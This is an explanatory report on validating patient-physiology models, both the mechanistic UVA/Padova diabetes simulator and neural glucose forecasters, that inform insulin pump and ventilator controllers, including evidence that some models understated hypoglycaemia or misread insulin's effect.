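# Validating learned models of patient physiology before they control insulin pumps and ventilators

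## How a patient model steers a device, and what validating it means

A closed-loop medical device repeatedly measures a patient, computes a treatment and delivers it. Insulin pumps that read a glucose sensor work this way, and so do some mechanical ventilators. Other closed-loop devices hold blood pressure, body temperature or depth of anaesthesia near a target. Device makers need to know in advance how a body will respond. Glucose, for example, keeps falling long after a pump has delivered insulin, and the pump cannot take the insulin back. Makers therefore use patient simulators, models that predict how a patient's measurements will change under a given treatment. Engineers have traditionally written these models as equations of physiology, but many now fit them to patient data, often with neural networks. A fitted model can match past records closely and still be badly wrong about a treatment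 that the records do not contain. How much evidence a model needs before it influences a dose depends on what it does in the device.

### The loop in an insulin pump and in a ventilator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for device makers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), divides the control loop into three parts. A sensor measures something about the patient. A control algorithm, or controller, compares the reading with a target and computes the next treatment. An actuator, such as a pump or a gas blender, delivers it. The treatment changes the body, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats.

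Automated insulin delivery (AID) mostly serves people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin reads glucose, a controller on the pump or a phone calculates a dose, and the pump infuses rapid-acting insulin under the skin. FDA's *Product Classification* treats the controller as a separate device, software that calculates doses from glucose and other inputs and commands a connected pump. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial systems commonly adjust delivery every five minutes. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time in range is the share of time it stays within those limits. A reading below 70 is hypoglycaemia, and one below 54 is clinically serious.

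Glucose sensing and insulin action are both slow in this loop. The sensor reads the fluid between cells, where glucose lags behind the blood (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. A controller that reacts only to the current reading therefore always responds too late to a meal, and an excessive dose keeps acting after the controller stops the pump. These delays help explain why nearly all commercial systems are hybrids, in which the user still enters the carbohydrate in each meal.

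On a ventilator the sensor can be a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a finger. The controller compares the estimate with a target and changes the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes in. It may also change the positive end-expiratory pressure, which the machine keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath so that they do not collapse. FDA uses oxygen control in newborns to illustrate a difficulty that insulin pumps share. The goal is to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible in a newborn, so the controller has to work from the oximeter's approximation. A ventilator also runs a much faster loop within each breath, opening and closing valves so that airway pressure follows a set curve. A model for that loop has to predict how the lungs and tubing respond to a burst of air over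 fractions of a second.

Patients respond differently to the same treatment, and one patient's response changes with illness, other drugs and the time of day. Meals and movement disturb it further. A controller has to handle all of this, and a patient model can help in three ways.

### Test bench, predictor, training ground

As a test bench, the model stands in for the patient while engineers try out a controller. They can simulate everything, including the sensor and pump, or connect the real device to a simulated patient, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. FDA supports simulation because animal and clinical studies may be unable to cover every relevant combination of patient, disturbance and fault. A model used this way never sets a dose for a real person, but errors in it can lead engineers to misjudge the controller. If simulated patients recover from low glucose more easily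 than real ones, a dangerous controller can pass. If they are too fragile, a good controller can fail and its makers lose time. A clinical trial can still reveal a false pass, but only if it includes the situation that the simulator got wrong. It may well not, because the main reason for simulating is to test rare situations.

When used as a predictor, the model runs inside the device, usually as part of model predictive control. Every few minutes, the controller estimates the patient's present state from the newest glucose reading and the record of recent insulin, then simulates several insulin schedules over the period ahead. It scores each schedule by how far the predicted glucose strays from the target, delivers the first step of the best one, and repeats the process with the next reading. Prediction horizons of 30 to 60 minutes are the most common, according to Galeano and colleagues.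 Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA device records, lists 30 minutes for Control-IQ, the pump maker Tandem's controller, and up to six hours for Tidepool Loop, a phone app that controls a pump.

An error in the model's prediction becomes an error in the dose within the same cycle. The controller then uses the next readings to correct part of it, so prediction errors matter less than they might seem to, although the delay in insulin action limits the correction. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues note that performance can deteriorate when the model does not fit a person's insulin sensitivity, meals or activity.

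A controller that uses an imperfect patient model can still outperform one that uses none. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the older alternative, computes the dose from the current distance to the target, the distance accumulated so far and the rate of change, without forecasting from a patient model. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a randomised crossover study in which participants spent 74.4% of the time in the target glucose range under personalised model predictive control and 63.7% under PID. After an unannounced 65-gram meal, glucose was 181 mg/dL under predictive control and 220 mg/dL under PID. Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly.

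A patient model can stand in for the patient while a program learns a policy, a rule that turns information about the patient into a treatment. In reinforcement learning, the program tries many treatments on simulated patients, receives a score for each outcome, and shifts towards the treatments that scored well. Nobody could allow that trial and error on people. The device then runs the finished policy without the simulator. Any error in the simulator carries over into the policy, often with no single number that an engineer could inspect or a clinician could adjust. Training also amplifies these errors, because the program will move towards treatments that the simulator overrates. If simulated insulin is too weak, or a simulated lung too tough, in just one range of conditions, that error can shape the whole policy.

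### Equations, data and mixtures of the two

Engineers can write any of these models in one line:

next state = f(state, treatment) + noise

For an insulin pump, the state includes current glucose, insulin that has not yet acted and food that the gut has not yet absorbed. The treatment is the next dose. The function f describes how the body moves from one state to the next, and the noise represents whatever f leaves out. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* (Vallée, 2026) uses this form and adds a second equation for the sensor, because a device gets only a noisy reading of part of the state.

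In a mechanistic simulator, people write f from physiology, typically as differential equations for how glucose and insulin move between parts of the body. The UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the FDA accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers, is one example. Such a simulator's parameters have a physical meaning, and its structure rules out some absurd predictions. If the equations make insulin speed up glucose uptake, the model will not predict that a correction dose raises glucose. Its predictions go wrong where its builders omitted something or chose parameters that do not suit the patient.

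A learned simulator takes f from data, usually by training a neural network to predict the next readings from earlier readings and treatments. The network can learn patterns that hand-written equations miss. But ordinary training rewards only a close match to the records, so the network may respond implausibly to doses absent from them, or even get the direction of the response wrong. Hybrid simulators keep physiological equations and use a network for part of them, such as how insulin sensitivity varies over the day. This restores some of the constraint on the simulator's responses, but only in the part the equations govern.

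Diabetes research has moved a long way towards fitting models to data. Sarani Rad, Jafarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management*, reviewed 28 studies and classed 14 models as data-driven, 10 as hybrid, 5 as mechanistic and 1 as purely conceptual, with some studies in more than one class. Most of the studies validated their models on past records or in simulation, and few ran clinical trials.

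That review concerns "digital twins", a term that authors use for different things. Sarani Rad and colleagues define a digital twin as a dynamic virtual representation of a physical system, continuously updated with real-world data. Their inclusion rule was looser, admitting studies of any patient-specific model that had a link to diabetes data and a purpose such as prediction, simulation or decision support, even if the model did not keep updating. Vallée finds the term applied to descriptive replicas, machine-learning forecasters, platforms for simulated trials and decision-support tools, and declines to impose one definition. For twins that compare treatments, Vallée looks for four parts: a representation of the patient's state, a link to measurements, a rule for updating, and an objective that ranks the outcomes.

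The narrow sense of the term, a model fitted to one patient and updated with that patient's data, is the most useful for judging a device because the updating can fail on its own. Vallée calls this failure drift. Small biases from delayed readings or a wrong assumption about sensor noise accumulate until the twin no longer matches the patient, though it remains internally consistent. Its short-term forecasts can stay acceptable as long as the treatment doesn't change, so a routine accuracy check may miss the problem.

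### Verification, validation and context of use

Verification means checking that the software solves the model's equations correctly. A programming mistake or too coarse a time step can make a good physiological model produce wrong results. Validation means checking that the predictions match reality, and FDA specifies in its guidance that this comparison should use independent data, which the developers did not use to build the model. In the same guidance, FDA also applies both terms to whole devices, where verification shows that the device meets its specifications and validation shows that the design meets its users' needs. A maker can therefore validate a device without validating the predictions of the patient model in it, or validate the predictions without validating the device.

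Verification can catch fewer errors in a learned simulator because a neural network has no separately stated equations of physiology that the software could solve wrongly. The network computes whatever function it learned in training, so nearly all of the checking has to be done through validation.

A model can be validated only for a context of use, meaning the exact question it is trusted to answer for particular patients and a particular decision. A glucose model might be good enough to warn an adult of a low reading half an hour ahead but useless for choosing the size of a child's correction dose. Vallée argues that the burden of validation should match the claim, and that accuracy under past clinical practice is not enough on its own when a model compares treatments. Past records show only what happened to each patient under the treatments they received, and a model that compares treatments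 must also be right about what would have happened under the others. Vallée recommends that developers publish a statement with each digital twin, listing its target population, prediction horizon, supported interventions, uncertainty bounds and known failure conditions.

An ordinary accuracy score does not show which interventions the data support. If clinicians or an older controller chose the treatments in the records, the model's average error on those records is an average over the states and doses that the old policy produced. A new controller produces different doses, which lead to different states. This change, called policy shift, can carry the model to the edge of its training distribution, where the records hold few or no examples.

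### A small error that becomes a dangerous dose

In an invented example, one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL once it has fully acted, a figure clinicians call insulin sensitivity. A model fitted to the person's records estimates 35. This error is easy to make because people often take a correction dose while a meal is still raising their glucose, which makes insulin look weaker than it is. The records come from a cautious policy that gave half-unit corrections.

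| Dose (units) | Fall the model predicts (mg/dL) | Real fall (mg/dL) | Error (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 2.8 | 98 | 140 | 42 |
| 4 | 140 | 200 | 60 |

The model is wrong by 7.5 mg/dL on past corrections, which sensor noise and the tail of a meal can easily hide. A test on fresh records from the same policy will show the same small error. A new controller then uses the model to bring glucose from 250 down to 110 mg/dL. It divides the required fall of 140 by the model's 35 mg/dL per unit and gives 4 units. Real glucose falls by 200 and ends at 50, which is clinically serious hypoglycaemia. The right dose was 2.8 units. The model's error is still 15 mg/dL per unit, but the dose is eight times larger than in past corrections, so the total error is too. This case is mild because the error grows in proportion to the dose. A neural network's error outside its training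 data need not be proportional to the dose.

If the engineers had tested this controller on a simulator with the same sensitivity of 35, the simulated patient's glucose would have landed exactly on 110 and the controller would have passed. FDA notes that the model used to design a controller will generally differ from the model used to evaluate it, and that the design model is the simpler one. In this case, the evaluation model would have needed a sensitivity estimate from different evidence rather than more detail.

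Feedback would make the result less severe. If the controller gave at most one unit at a time and waited for each to take full effect, glucose would fall from 250 to 200, 150 and then 100, where the controller would stop, 10 mg/dL under its target. But each wait would last hours, and glucose would stay high in the meantime. Controllers avoid this wait by predicting each dose's effect, so they depend on the sensitivity figure.

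### What the cleared insulin controllers contain

Most commercial insulin controllers choose doses using model predictive control or other engineered rules rather than a neural network. Galeano and colleagues classify CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ as model predictive control systems, and the MiniMed 780G as a PID system. The MD-Logic system uses fuzzy logic, which encodes clinicians' reasoning as graded if-then rules. Many of the predictive systems add fixed safety constraints.

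The term "model predictive control" does not specify where the model comes from, because the method works with any f. Commercial systems already differ in how they obtain insulin sensitivity, the figure that went wrong in the invented case. With Tidepool Loop, a clinician enters the initial value. CamAPS FX starts from body weight and total daily insulin and then recalculates sensitivity as it runs, as the crossover study *Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro* describes. CamAPS FX therefore learns from the patient's own data, but it adjusts only a few quantities and does not learn the whole of f.

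It is unclear whether any cleared controller contains a learned patient model. Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* lists 20 FDA authorisations in this category from eight makers between December 2019 and April 2026, and FDA cleared another controller, Insulet's Omnipod 6 algorithm, on 29 June 2026. The list gives names, makers, dates and decisions, but not how the software represents the patient. One candidate is DBLG2, from the French company Diabeloop, which FDA (2025) cleared on 19 December 2025. Innolitics tags a record of this device "AI/ML", but the tag does not identify which part of the software, if any, its makers fitted to patient data, or whether that part predicts glucose.

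## The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator and the low blood sugars it missed

Engineers need to test any controller before a person wears it. In type 1 diabetes research, they have often used the UVA/Padova simulator, a mechanistic model from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used its first version, according to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014). Its builders based each term on physiology and could inspect every one, but for five years it produced too few episodes of low blood glucose.

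### From a meal and a dose to a sensor reading

The simulator tracks glucose and insulin as they move between compartments, which are idealised pools such as the stomach, blood and muscles. Visentin's 2016 doctoral thesis at Padova, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives the equations.

A meal enters the stomach as a solid, turns to liquid, and passes through the gut into the blood. The stomach empties at a rate that depends on how much glucose it still holds. The pump delivers insulin under the skin, where some of it is in clusters that break up into single molecules. Clusters and single molecules enter the blood at different rates. The liver and other tissues break insulin down, and insulin in the blood acts on the liver and muscles only after a further delay.

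All of this feeds one balance:

change in blood glucose = absorption from the meal + production by the liver − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − net flow into the tissues

The brain and red cells use glucose at a constant rate, and the kidneys lose it only above a threshold. The two terms that insulin controls are the liver's production and the use of glucose by muscle and fat:

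liver production = a − b × blood glucose − c × delayed insulin

tissue use = (d + e × delayed insulin) × tissue glucose / (K + tissue glucose)

Each virtual patient has its own fixed parameter values, and c and e set how sensitive the liver and the tissues are to insulin. When glucose falls, the liver makes more and the tissues take up less, and both changes slow the fall. The value of e is the same at 60 mg/dL as at 160, and the modellers later identified this assumption as a likely cause of the missing lows.

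The simulator models the glucose sensor and insulin pump as well as the body. The sensor model delays the glucose signal, as the fluid under the skin does, and adds a calibration error and random noise in which each value depends on the one before. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009), the simulator's founding paper, describes versions for three commercial sensors and two pumps. It compares the simulated errors of one sensor with those of 56 real ones worn by 28 patients and reports no significant difference between the two distributions.

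### Healthy volunteers and invented patients

Blood measurements alone cannot determine the values of so many parameters. If glucose falls slowly after a meal, insulin may be having a weak effect or the liver may be making more glucose, and both explanations can fit the same curve. The modellers therefore used a study of 204 healthy people in which researchers had measured the flows of glucose as well as its level. Each volunteer ate a meal containing chemically labelled glucose while receiving two other labelled forms through a vein. The three labels let the researchers estimate separately how much glucose came from the meal, how much the liver produced and how much the tissues used. The modellers then fitted each process separately, using the measured values of its inputs.

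The modellers had a list of parameter values for each volunteer. They calculated the average list and how the values varied together, then drew new lists at random from the resulting distribution. Each new list is one virtual patient, and the simulator has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

None of the 204 volunteers had diabetes. To represent people who do, the modellers replaced insulin from the pancreas with insulin absorbed from under the skin, using values from the literature. They assumed that people with diabetes vary as much as healthy people do, but adjusted the averages. For example, Dalla Man and colleagues report higher glucose production by the liver. The modellers also set insulin sensitivity higher for children than for adults, and lower for adolescents.

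The data also covered only one meal per volunteer. Healthy people do not usually become hypoglycaemic in ordinary conditions, so the data included almost nothing about a body with too much insulin, and low glucose was at the edge of the training distribution. Models built from physiological equations have such an edge too, because their builders choose the form of each equation and fit its parameters in the range they can observe.

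### What the FDA accepted in January 2008

The FDA accepted the simulator on 18 January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop controllers. On 17 April it allowed a closed-loop trial in people based on simulation alone (both dates are from Cobelli, 2022, *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*). Investigators in a research consortium then had the Jaeb Center, which held a full copy of the simulator, check their controllers before they applied to the FDA. They sent the center 140 versions from about 16 projects.

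Kovatchev and colleagues argued that a large virtual population would account for differences between people better than a small animal study. Simulation also allows tests that nobody could run on a person. In one, a simulated pump emptied its 300-unit reservoir at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour. Blood sugar fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient with very high insulin sensitivity, and took more than two hours in one with very low sensitivity. Engineers can use such figures to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

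The FDA accepted the simulator for certain preclinical experiments, a fairly narrow context of use, but not in place of human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people, and called simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They also thought it premature to say that the simulator had an FDA approval label.

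Early trials went well. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reported that closed-loop control cut night-time episodes of blood sugar below 70 mg/dL from 23 to 5, compared with ordinary pump treatment. The share of the night spent between 70 and 140 mg/dL rose from 64% to 78%. These results are good evidence for the controller but weaker evidence for the simulator, because a controller can work well in people even if the model used to test it understates some risks.

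### Half of the low episodes were missing

The founding paper reports that the virtual patients reproduced the spread of insulin correction factors in real patients, the glucose traces of children in a sensor study, and traces from adults in whom researchers had induced moderate hypoglycaemia. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that in later closed-loop trials, hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real patients than in the virtual ones. That paper tested both the 2008 version of the simulator and a revised 2013 version against a trial. The Padova thesis gives the analysis in more detail.

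The trial had 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, who each stayed in hospital twice for 22 hours, once with a closed-loop controller and once without. They ate dinner and breakfast during each stay, which gave 96 glucose traces after meals. For each trace, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and the same insulin at the same times, then picked the one whose glucose curve was closest to the real trace. Visentin then used a method designed for judging glucose sensors to class each simulated point as accurate, harmlessly wrong or dangerously wrong.

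| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Episodes of high glucose (above 180 mg/dL) | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Episodes of low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time below 70 mg/dL | 4.04% | 2.52% | 6.22% |
| Points in the low range that were accurate or harmlessly wrong | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |

The 2008 version of the simulator matched patients' real average glucose to within 1 mg/dL but missed about half of the low episodes. In the normal and high ranges, more than 99% of its points were accurate or harmlessly wrong. It would have easily passed a validation that pooled all the readings, even though it did poorly in the low range that a safety test is meant to check, because real patients spent only 4% of their time below 70 mg/dL.

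The matching procedure was also lenient. It tested only whether some virtual adult behaved like the real one on one occasion, not whether the simulator could predict that person. The match often differed greatly from the real person, and the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers was off by 67% on average. Even with a hundred sets of parameters available for every trace, the 2008 version still missed the low blood sugars, which suggests that the problem was in the equations rather than an unlucky sample of patients.

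The 2008 version simulated high glucose well but missed some low blood sugars, so a developer using it to choose between a cautious controller and an aggressive one would have seen the full benefit of the aggressive one but only part of its harm.

### The 2013 changes

The modellers changed how the tissues use glucose at low levels. Experimenters can hold a person's insulin high and infuse just enough glucose to keep the blood at a chosen level, and the amount they need shows how strongly the insulin is acting. In people with type 1 diabetes, such experiments had shown that insulin's effect grows once glucose drops below a certain point. The 2013 version therefore multiplies the insulin effect by an extra factor:

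tissue use = (d + e × delayed insulin × (1 + r × risk)) × tissue glucose / (K + tissue glucose)

The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's fasting level. It grows as glucose falls below that level and stops growing at 60 mg/dL. Insulin now lowers glucose more strongly when glucose is low.

Dalla Man and colleagues tested this idea on 32 people with type 1 diabetes. Researchers lowered each person's glucose by 1 mg/dL a minute until it reached 50. The team added the new term to a simpler glucose model, fitted the model to the readings down to 60, and used it to predict the readings below that. The predictions were lower than the real readings. The team had expected this because the simpler model left out counter-regulation, the body's defence against low glucose. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment used no labelled glucose, so it could not measure the liver's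 response separately.

The other main addition in the 2013 version was counter-regulation, the body's response to low glucose. When a virtual patient's glucose is low or falling quickly, the pancreas secretes more glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver produce more glucose after a delay. This response weakens over years of diabetes, so the modellers used statistics on the age at which people develop the disease to assign each virtual patient a duration of illness.

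Adding glucagon alone would have made lows even rarer, because glucagon raises glucose. The extra lows in the 2013 version must therefore come from the stronger glucose uptake and a new virtual population whose fasting glucose averages about 120 mg/dL instead of 140. The modellers also began to reject virtual patients with implausible parameters, including the most extreme combinations. This removes patients who could not exist, but it may also remove some who resemble rare real patients, for whom a safety test is most useful.

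The 2013 version matched real patients much better, but not exactly. It produced 32 low episodes against 37 real ones, yet its virtual patients spent about 50% more time below 70 mg/dL than the real patients did. The simulated lows were fewer but longer, which suggests that virtual patients recover too slowly. For testing controllers, this is a safer error than missing lows, as the earlier version did. The comparison covers only 24 adults in hospital, so the virtual children and adolescents remain untested, and their parameters still rest on the same adjusted averages.

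### From one meal to one day

A closed-loop controller runs day and night, but the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator only for a single-meal scenario. Dalla Man and colleagues wrote that users could simulate several meals in a row, but that the results would not be realistic because each virtual patient's parameters never changed. The trial comparison ran into the same limit, as no single virtual adult could match one real person at both dinner and breakfast.

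Visentin then fitted the model to data from 47 people with type 1 diabetes, who each had three 23-hour hospital stays. The fit was unsatisfactory when insulin sensitivity stayed constant through the day and good when it could differ between breakfast and later meals. A study that used labelled glucose in 20 patients then found lower average sensitivity at breakfast, although the difference was not statistically significant and people varied widely. Visentin sorted the daily courses of sensitivity into seven patterns and gave each virtual patient one of them. *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020) found that the simulator with fixed parameters could not describe a full day of one person's sensor readings from everyday life, and that a version whose parameters changed over time fitted them much better.

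Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, added these daily patterns to a new version, along with the early-morning rise in glucose that many people have, newer fast-acting and inhaled insulins, and new models of sensor error. They describe this version as valid for a single day. Later work, such as *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, added the long-acting insulins that people inject instead of using a pump. According to Cobelli, the simulator was also used for the FDA's 2016 decision to let people dose insulin from the Dexcom G5 sensor without a confirming finger-prick. The analysis for that decision combined 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, then doubled the set to include people who do not notice their low blood sugars.

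Newer versions do not automatically replace older ones. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used the latest commercial release, with 33 virtual patients and constant insulin sensitivity, and acknowledged that this limits what simulations of several meals can show. The model also did not account for exercise, so Visentin had to cut the exercise period out of the 47-person data. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes a virtual population that another group built with exercise included.

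### What a good score on simglucose means

Many researchers who train controllers with machine learning use simglucose, a free program intended only for research (Xie, 2018, *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*). It reimplements the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator and has 30 virtual patients (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children). It includes sensor and pump models, can generate random meals, and follows a standard interface for reinforcement learning. By default, the reward at each step is the drop in a glucose risk index since the previous step.

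Licensing helps explain why researchers use the oldest equations. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), the official 2013 and 2017 versions have no academic licence. The paper uses the 2008 version because it is open, but acknowledges that it simulates hypoglycaemia poorly.

Other papers cite FDA approval in support of simglucose. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a learned controller on 20 simglucose patients and describes the underlying simulator as FDA-approved, with "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability". But the FDA accepted the original UVA/Padova software, as a substitute for animal tests in single-meal studies. Simglucose is a separate program that would need its own verification, and most experiments with it run for longer than a meal. *A Principled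 Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) uses simglucose to compare two versions of the same dosing software, but is more careful. It notes that simglucose is not the FDA-accepted simulator and is not guaranteed to match everyday use.

A good score in simglucose shows that the controller can cope with delayed insulin, noisy readings and 30 different simulated patients without becoming unstable. The simulator also lets researchers compare two controllers on identical meals. A controller that causes many lows there is probably dangerous, since the 2008 equations tend to understate lows. In the founding paper, for example, a simulated PID controller gave too much insulin and caused lows a few hours after meals, as a similar controller had done in people.

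A low rate of hypoglycaemia in simglucose is much weaker evidence about a controller's safety. Researchers can't correct the rate by doubling the number of lows, because the factor of two comes from 24 adults on the doses they received in one trial. A more aggressive controller would push patients further into the range where the equations are wrong. A policy trained by reinforcement learning will tend to do that, because extra insulin does less harm in these equations than in a real body.

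Holding back some of the virtual patients for testing helps only a little. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used 18 of the 30 patients in one such implementation for training, six for tuning and the remaining six, two from each age group, for testing. This shows whether a policy transfers to patients with different parameters, but all 30 follow the same equations, so any error in those equations is present in both training and testing. Running the finished controller on the 2013 equations would be a harder test, because insulin there acts more strongly as glucose falls.

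## Neural glucose models that forecast well but misread insulin

The UVA/Padova equations fix the direction of insulin's effect in advance, but an ordinary neural network has to learn it from records of how people used insulin. Several groups have found networks that forecast glucose well but whose predictions respond to extra insulin weakly, not at all, or in the wrong direction.

### Why insulin goes with high glucose in the records

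People take insulin when they eat or when their glucose is high, and automated controllers deliver more when glucose is rising. Large doses therefore appear in the records next to high readings. In the invented figures below, each unit of insulin lowers one person's glucose by 30 mg/dL over two hours.

| Occasion | Glucose at the start (mg/dL) | Insulin taken (units) | Glucose two hours later | Glucose two hours later without the insulin |
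|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning | 110 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Snack | 120 | 1 | 130 | 160 |
| Lunch | 140 | 3 | 160 | 250 |
| Large dinner | 160 | 5 | 190 | 340 |

No real record contains the last column. In the other columns, glucose two hours later is about 16 mg/dL higher for each extra unit of insulin, although the true effect is a fall of 30. Using the change in glucose instead doesn't help, because glucose also rose more at higher doses, by 0, 10, 20 and 30 mg/dL. Food caused both the dose and the rise. Statisticians call this confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome.

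Recording the food would help only partly, because people match their doses to their meals, which leaves a model few examples of large meals without large doses to learn from. Many records also lack the food. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested glucose forecasters on data from four clinical trials, only one of which had usable carbohydrate records.

Namazi and Shakeri also measured how misleading the records are. They ran a copy of the Control-IQ controller on virtual adults from the UVA/Padova simulator. In the resulting records, each extra unit of basal insulin, the pump's slow background delivery, was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher. When they changed the delivery themselves and kept the person, history and meals the same, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. For boluses, the single doses that cover a meal or correct a high, the two figures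 were +7.5 and −3.3 mg/dL. The 65.5 figure is probably so large because a controller responds to big swings in glucose with small changes in basal delivery.

*The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) examined a learned simulator in which insulin raised glucose overall. The simulator was partly right, since its insulin lowered glucose most at 45 to 55 minutes after a dose. But it also predicted a considerable rise five minutes after the dose, far too early for insulin to have any real effect. *FlatASCEND* (2026) reports that insulin also raised glucose in a model of clinical records, and attributes this error to doctors prescribing insulin for high glucose.

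Other networks barely respond to insulin. *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* tested a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory, and found that its forecasts were nearly the same with and without a bolus. This adds little to the error in ordinary training, because glucose changes only slightly in five minutes and the latest readings already predict most of what comes next.

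### A network for each of 25 people

Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, tested the same networks on both forecasting and insulin response. They used records from 13 people in a University of Manchester study and 12 people in the OhioT1DM dataset. They settled the design on the Manchester records and then applied it unchanged to the Ohio records, so the Ohio results are the cleaner test.

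Each person had their own LSTM, which predicted the next glucose reading, five minutes ahead, from the previous six hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrates, plus the time of day and whether it was a weekend. Its insulin input was mainly "insulin on board", an estimate of how much past insulin is still active. The team trained on the first 60% of each person's record, chose the best version on the next 20%, and tested on the last 20%. A network trained on so little data can turn out differently each time, so they trained every design from five random starting points, or seeds, for a total of 750 networks.

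The team compared a plain network with versions that added masking, a directional penalty, or both. Masking blanks out some past glucose readings at random during training, so that the network cannot simply copy the latest one. For the directional penalty, the team ran each training example again with 50% more insulin on board and penalised the network if its glucose forecast rose. They did the same with carbohydrates, penalising the network if its forecast fell.

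The plain network forecast the next reading best. Its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 7.00 mg/dL in Manchester and 5.02 in Ohio, the lowest of the six designs in both groups and with every random seed. The network with both additions had errors of 8.86 in Manchester and 12.29 in Ohio.

To forecast two hours ahead, the team fed each prediction back in as if it were a real reading, and repeated this 24 times. At 60 and 120 minutes, a rule that repeats the last reading, and so cannot represent insulin, beat every network in both groups. The networks did poorly partly because they had trained only on single steps, so the team trained the plain network further on multi-step forecasts. Its error at 120 minutes fell from 64.2 to 60.1 mg/dL in Manchester and from 67.9 to 63.5 in Ohio, still higher than the repeated reading's 58.9 and 58.4. A linear regression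 on the same inputs had the lowest error in Manchester, at 52.6, and the highest in Ohio, at 89.1.

For the insulin test, the team took ten starting points from each person's test records. They added 2, 4, 6, 10 or 15 units to the insulin on board, ran the network forward for two hours, and calculated the change in forecast glucose per added unit. For a plausible network, this change should be negative.

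| Method (Manchester / Ohio) | Error at 120 minutes (mg/dL) | Change in glucose per added unit (mg/dL) | People whose forecast rose with dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 58.9 / 58.4 | none | – |
| Plain network | 64.2 / 67.9 | −1.98 / −0.52 | 3 of 13 / 3 of 12 |
| Masking only | 66.4 / 73.0 | +0.07 / +1.70 | 6 of 13 / 5 of 12 |
| Masking and penalty | 69.3 / 72.5 | −5.24 / −3.37 | 1 of 13 / 0 of 12 |
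| Penalty only | 75.0 / 88.1 | −7.06 / −7.27 | – |

With masking but no penalty, the average response had the wrong sign in both groups. In an illustrative run for one person from each group, the team added 15 units of insulin, and this network forecast glucose climbing into the high range. Masking may have made things worse because a network without recent glucose data has to use other inputs, and in these records insulin is a sign that glucose is high. The study did not test that explanation, but it fits the last row, where the penalty without masking gave the strongest response.

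The penalty-only network also had the largest two-hour error in the table, so choosing by forecast error would have ruled out the design that responded most strongly to insulin. Masking plus penalty had a statistically significant advantage over the plain network only in Ohio, and Ibrahim and colleagues could not explain the difference between the groups.

The researchers stress that their test checks the direction of the response, not its size. The predicted sizes look poor. According to the study's records, one unit lowers glucose by a total of 32.1 mg/dL on average in the Manchester group, with a range of 14.0 to 72.7. Only part of that fall happens within two hours. If half does, glucose should fall by about 16 mg/dL per unit in that time, three times what the network with both additions predicted. A controller using this network to lower glucose by 50 mg/dL in two hours would order nearly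 10 units instead of about three. The predicted responses also had no significant relation to each person's recorded insulin sensitivity, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to be that person's digital twin.

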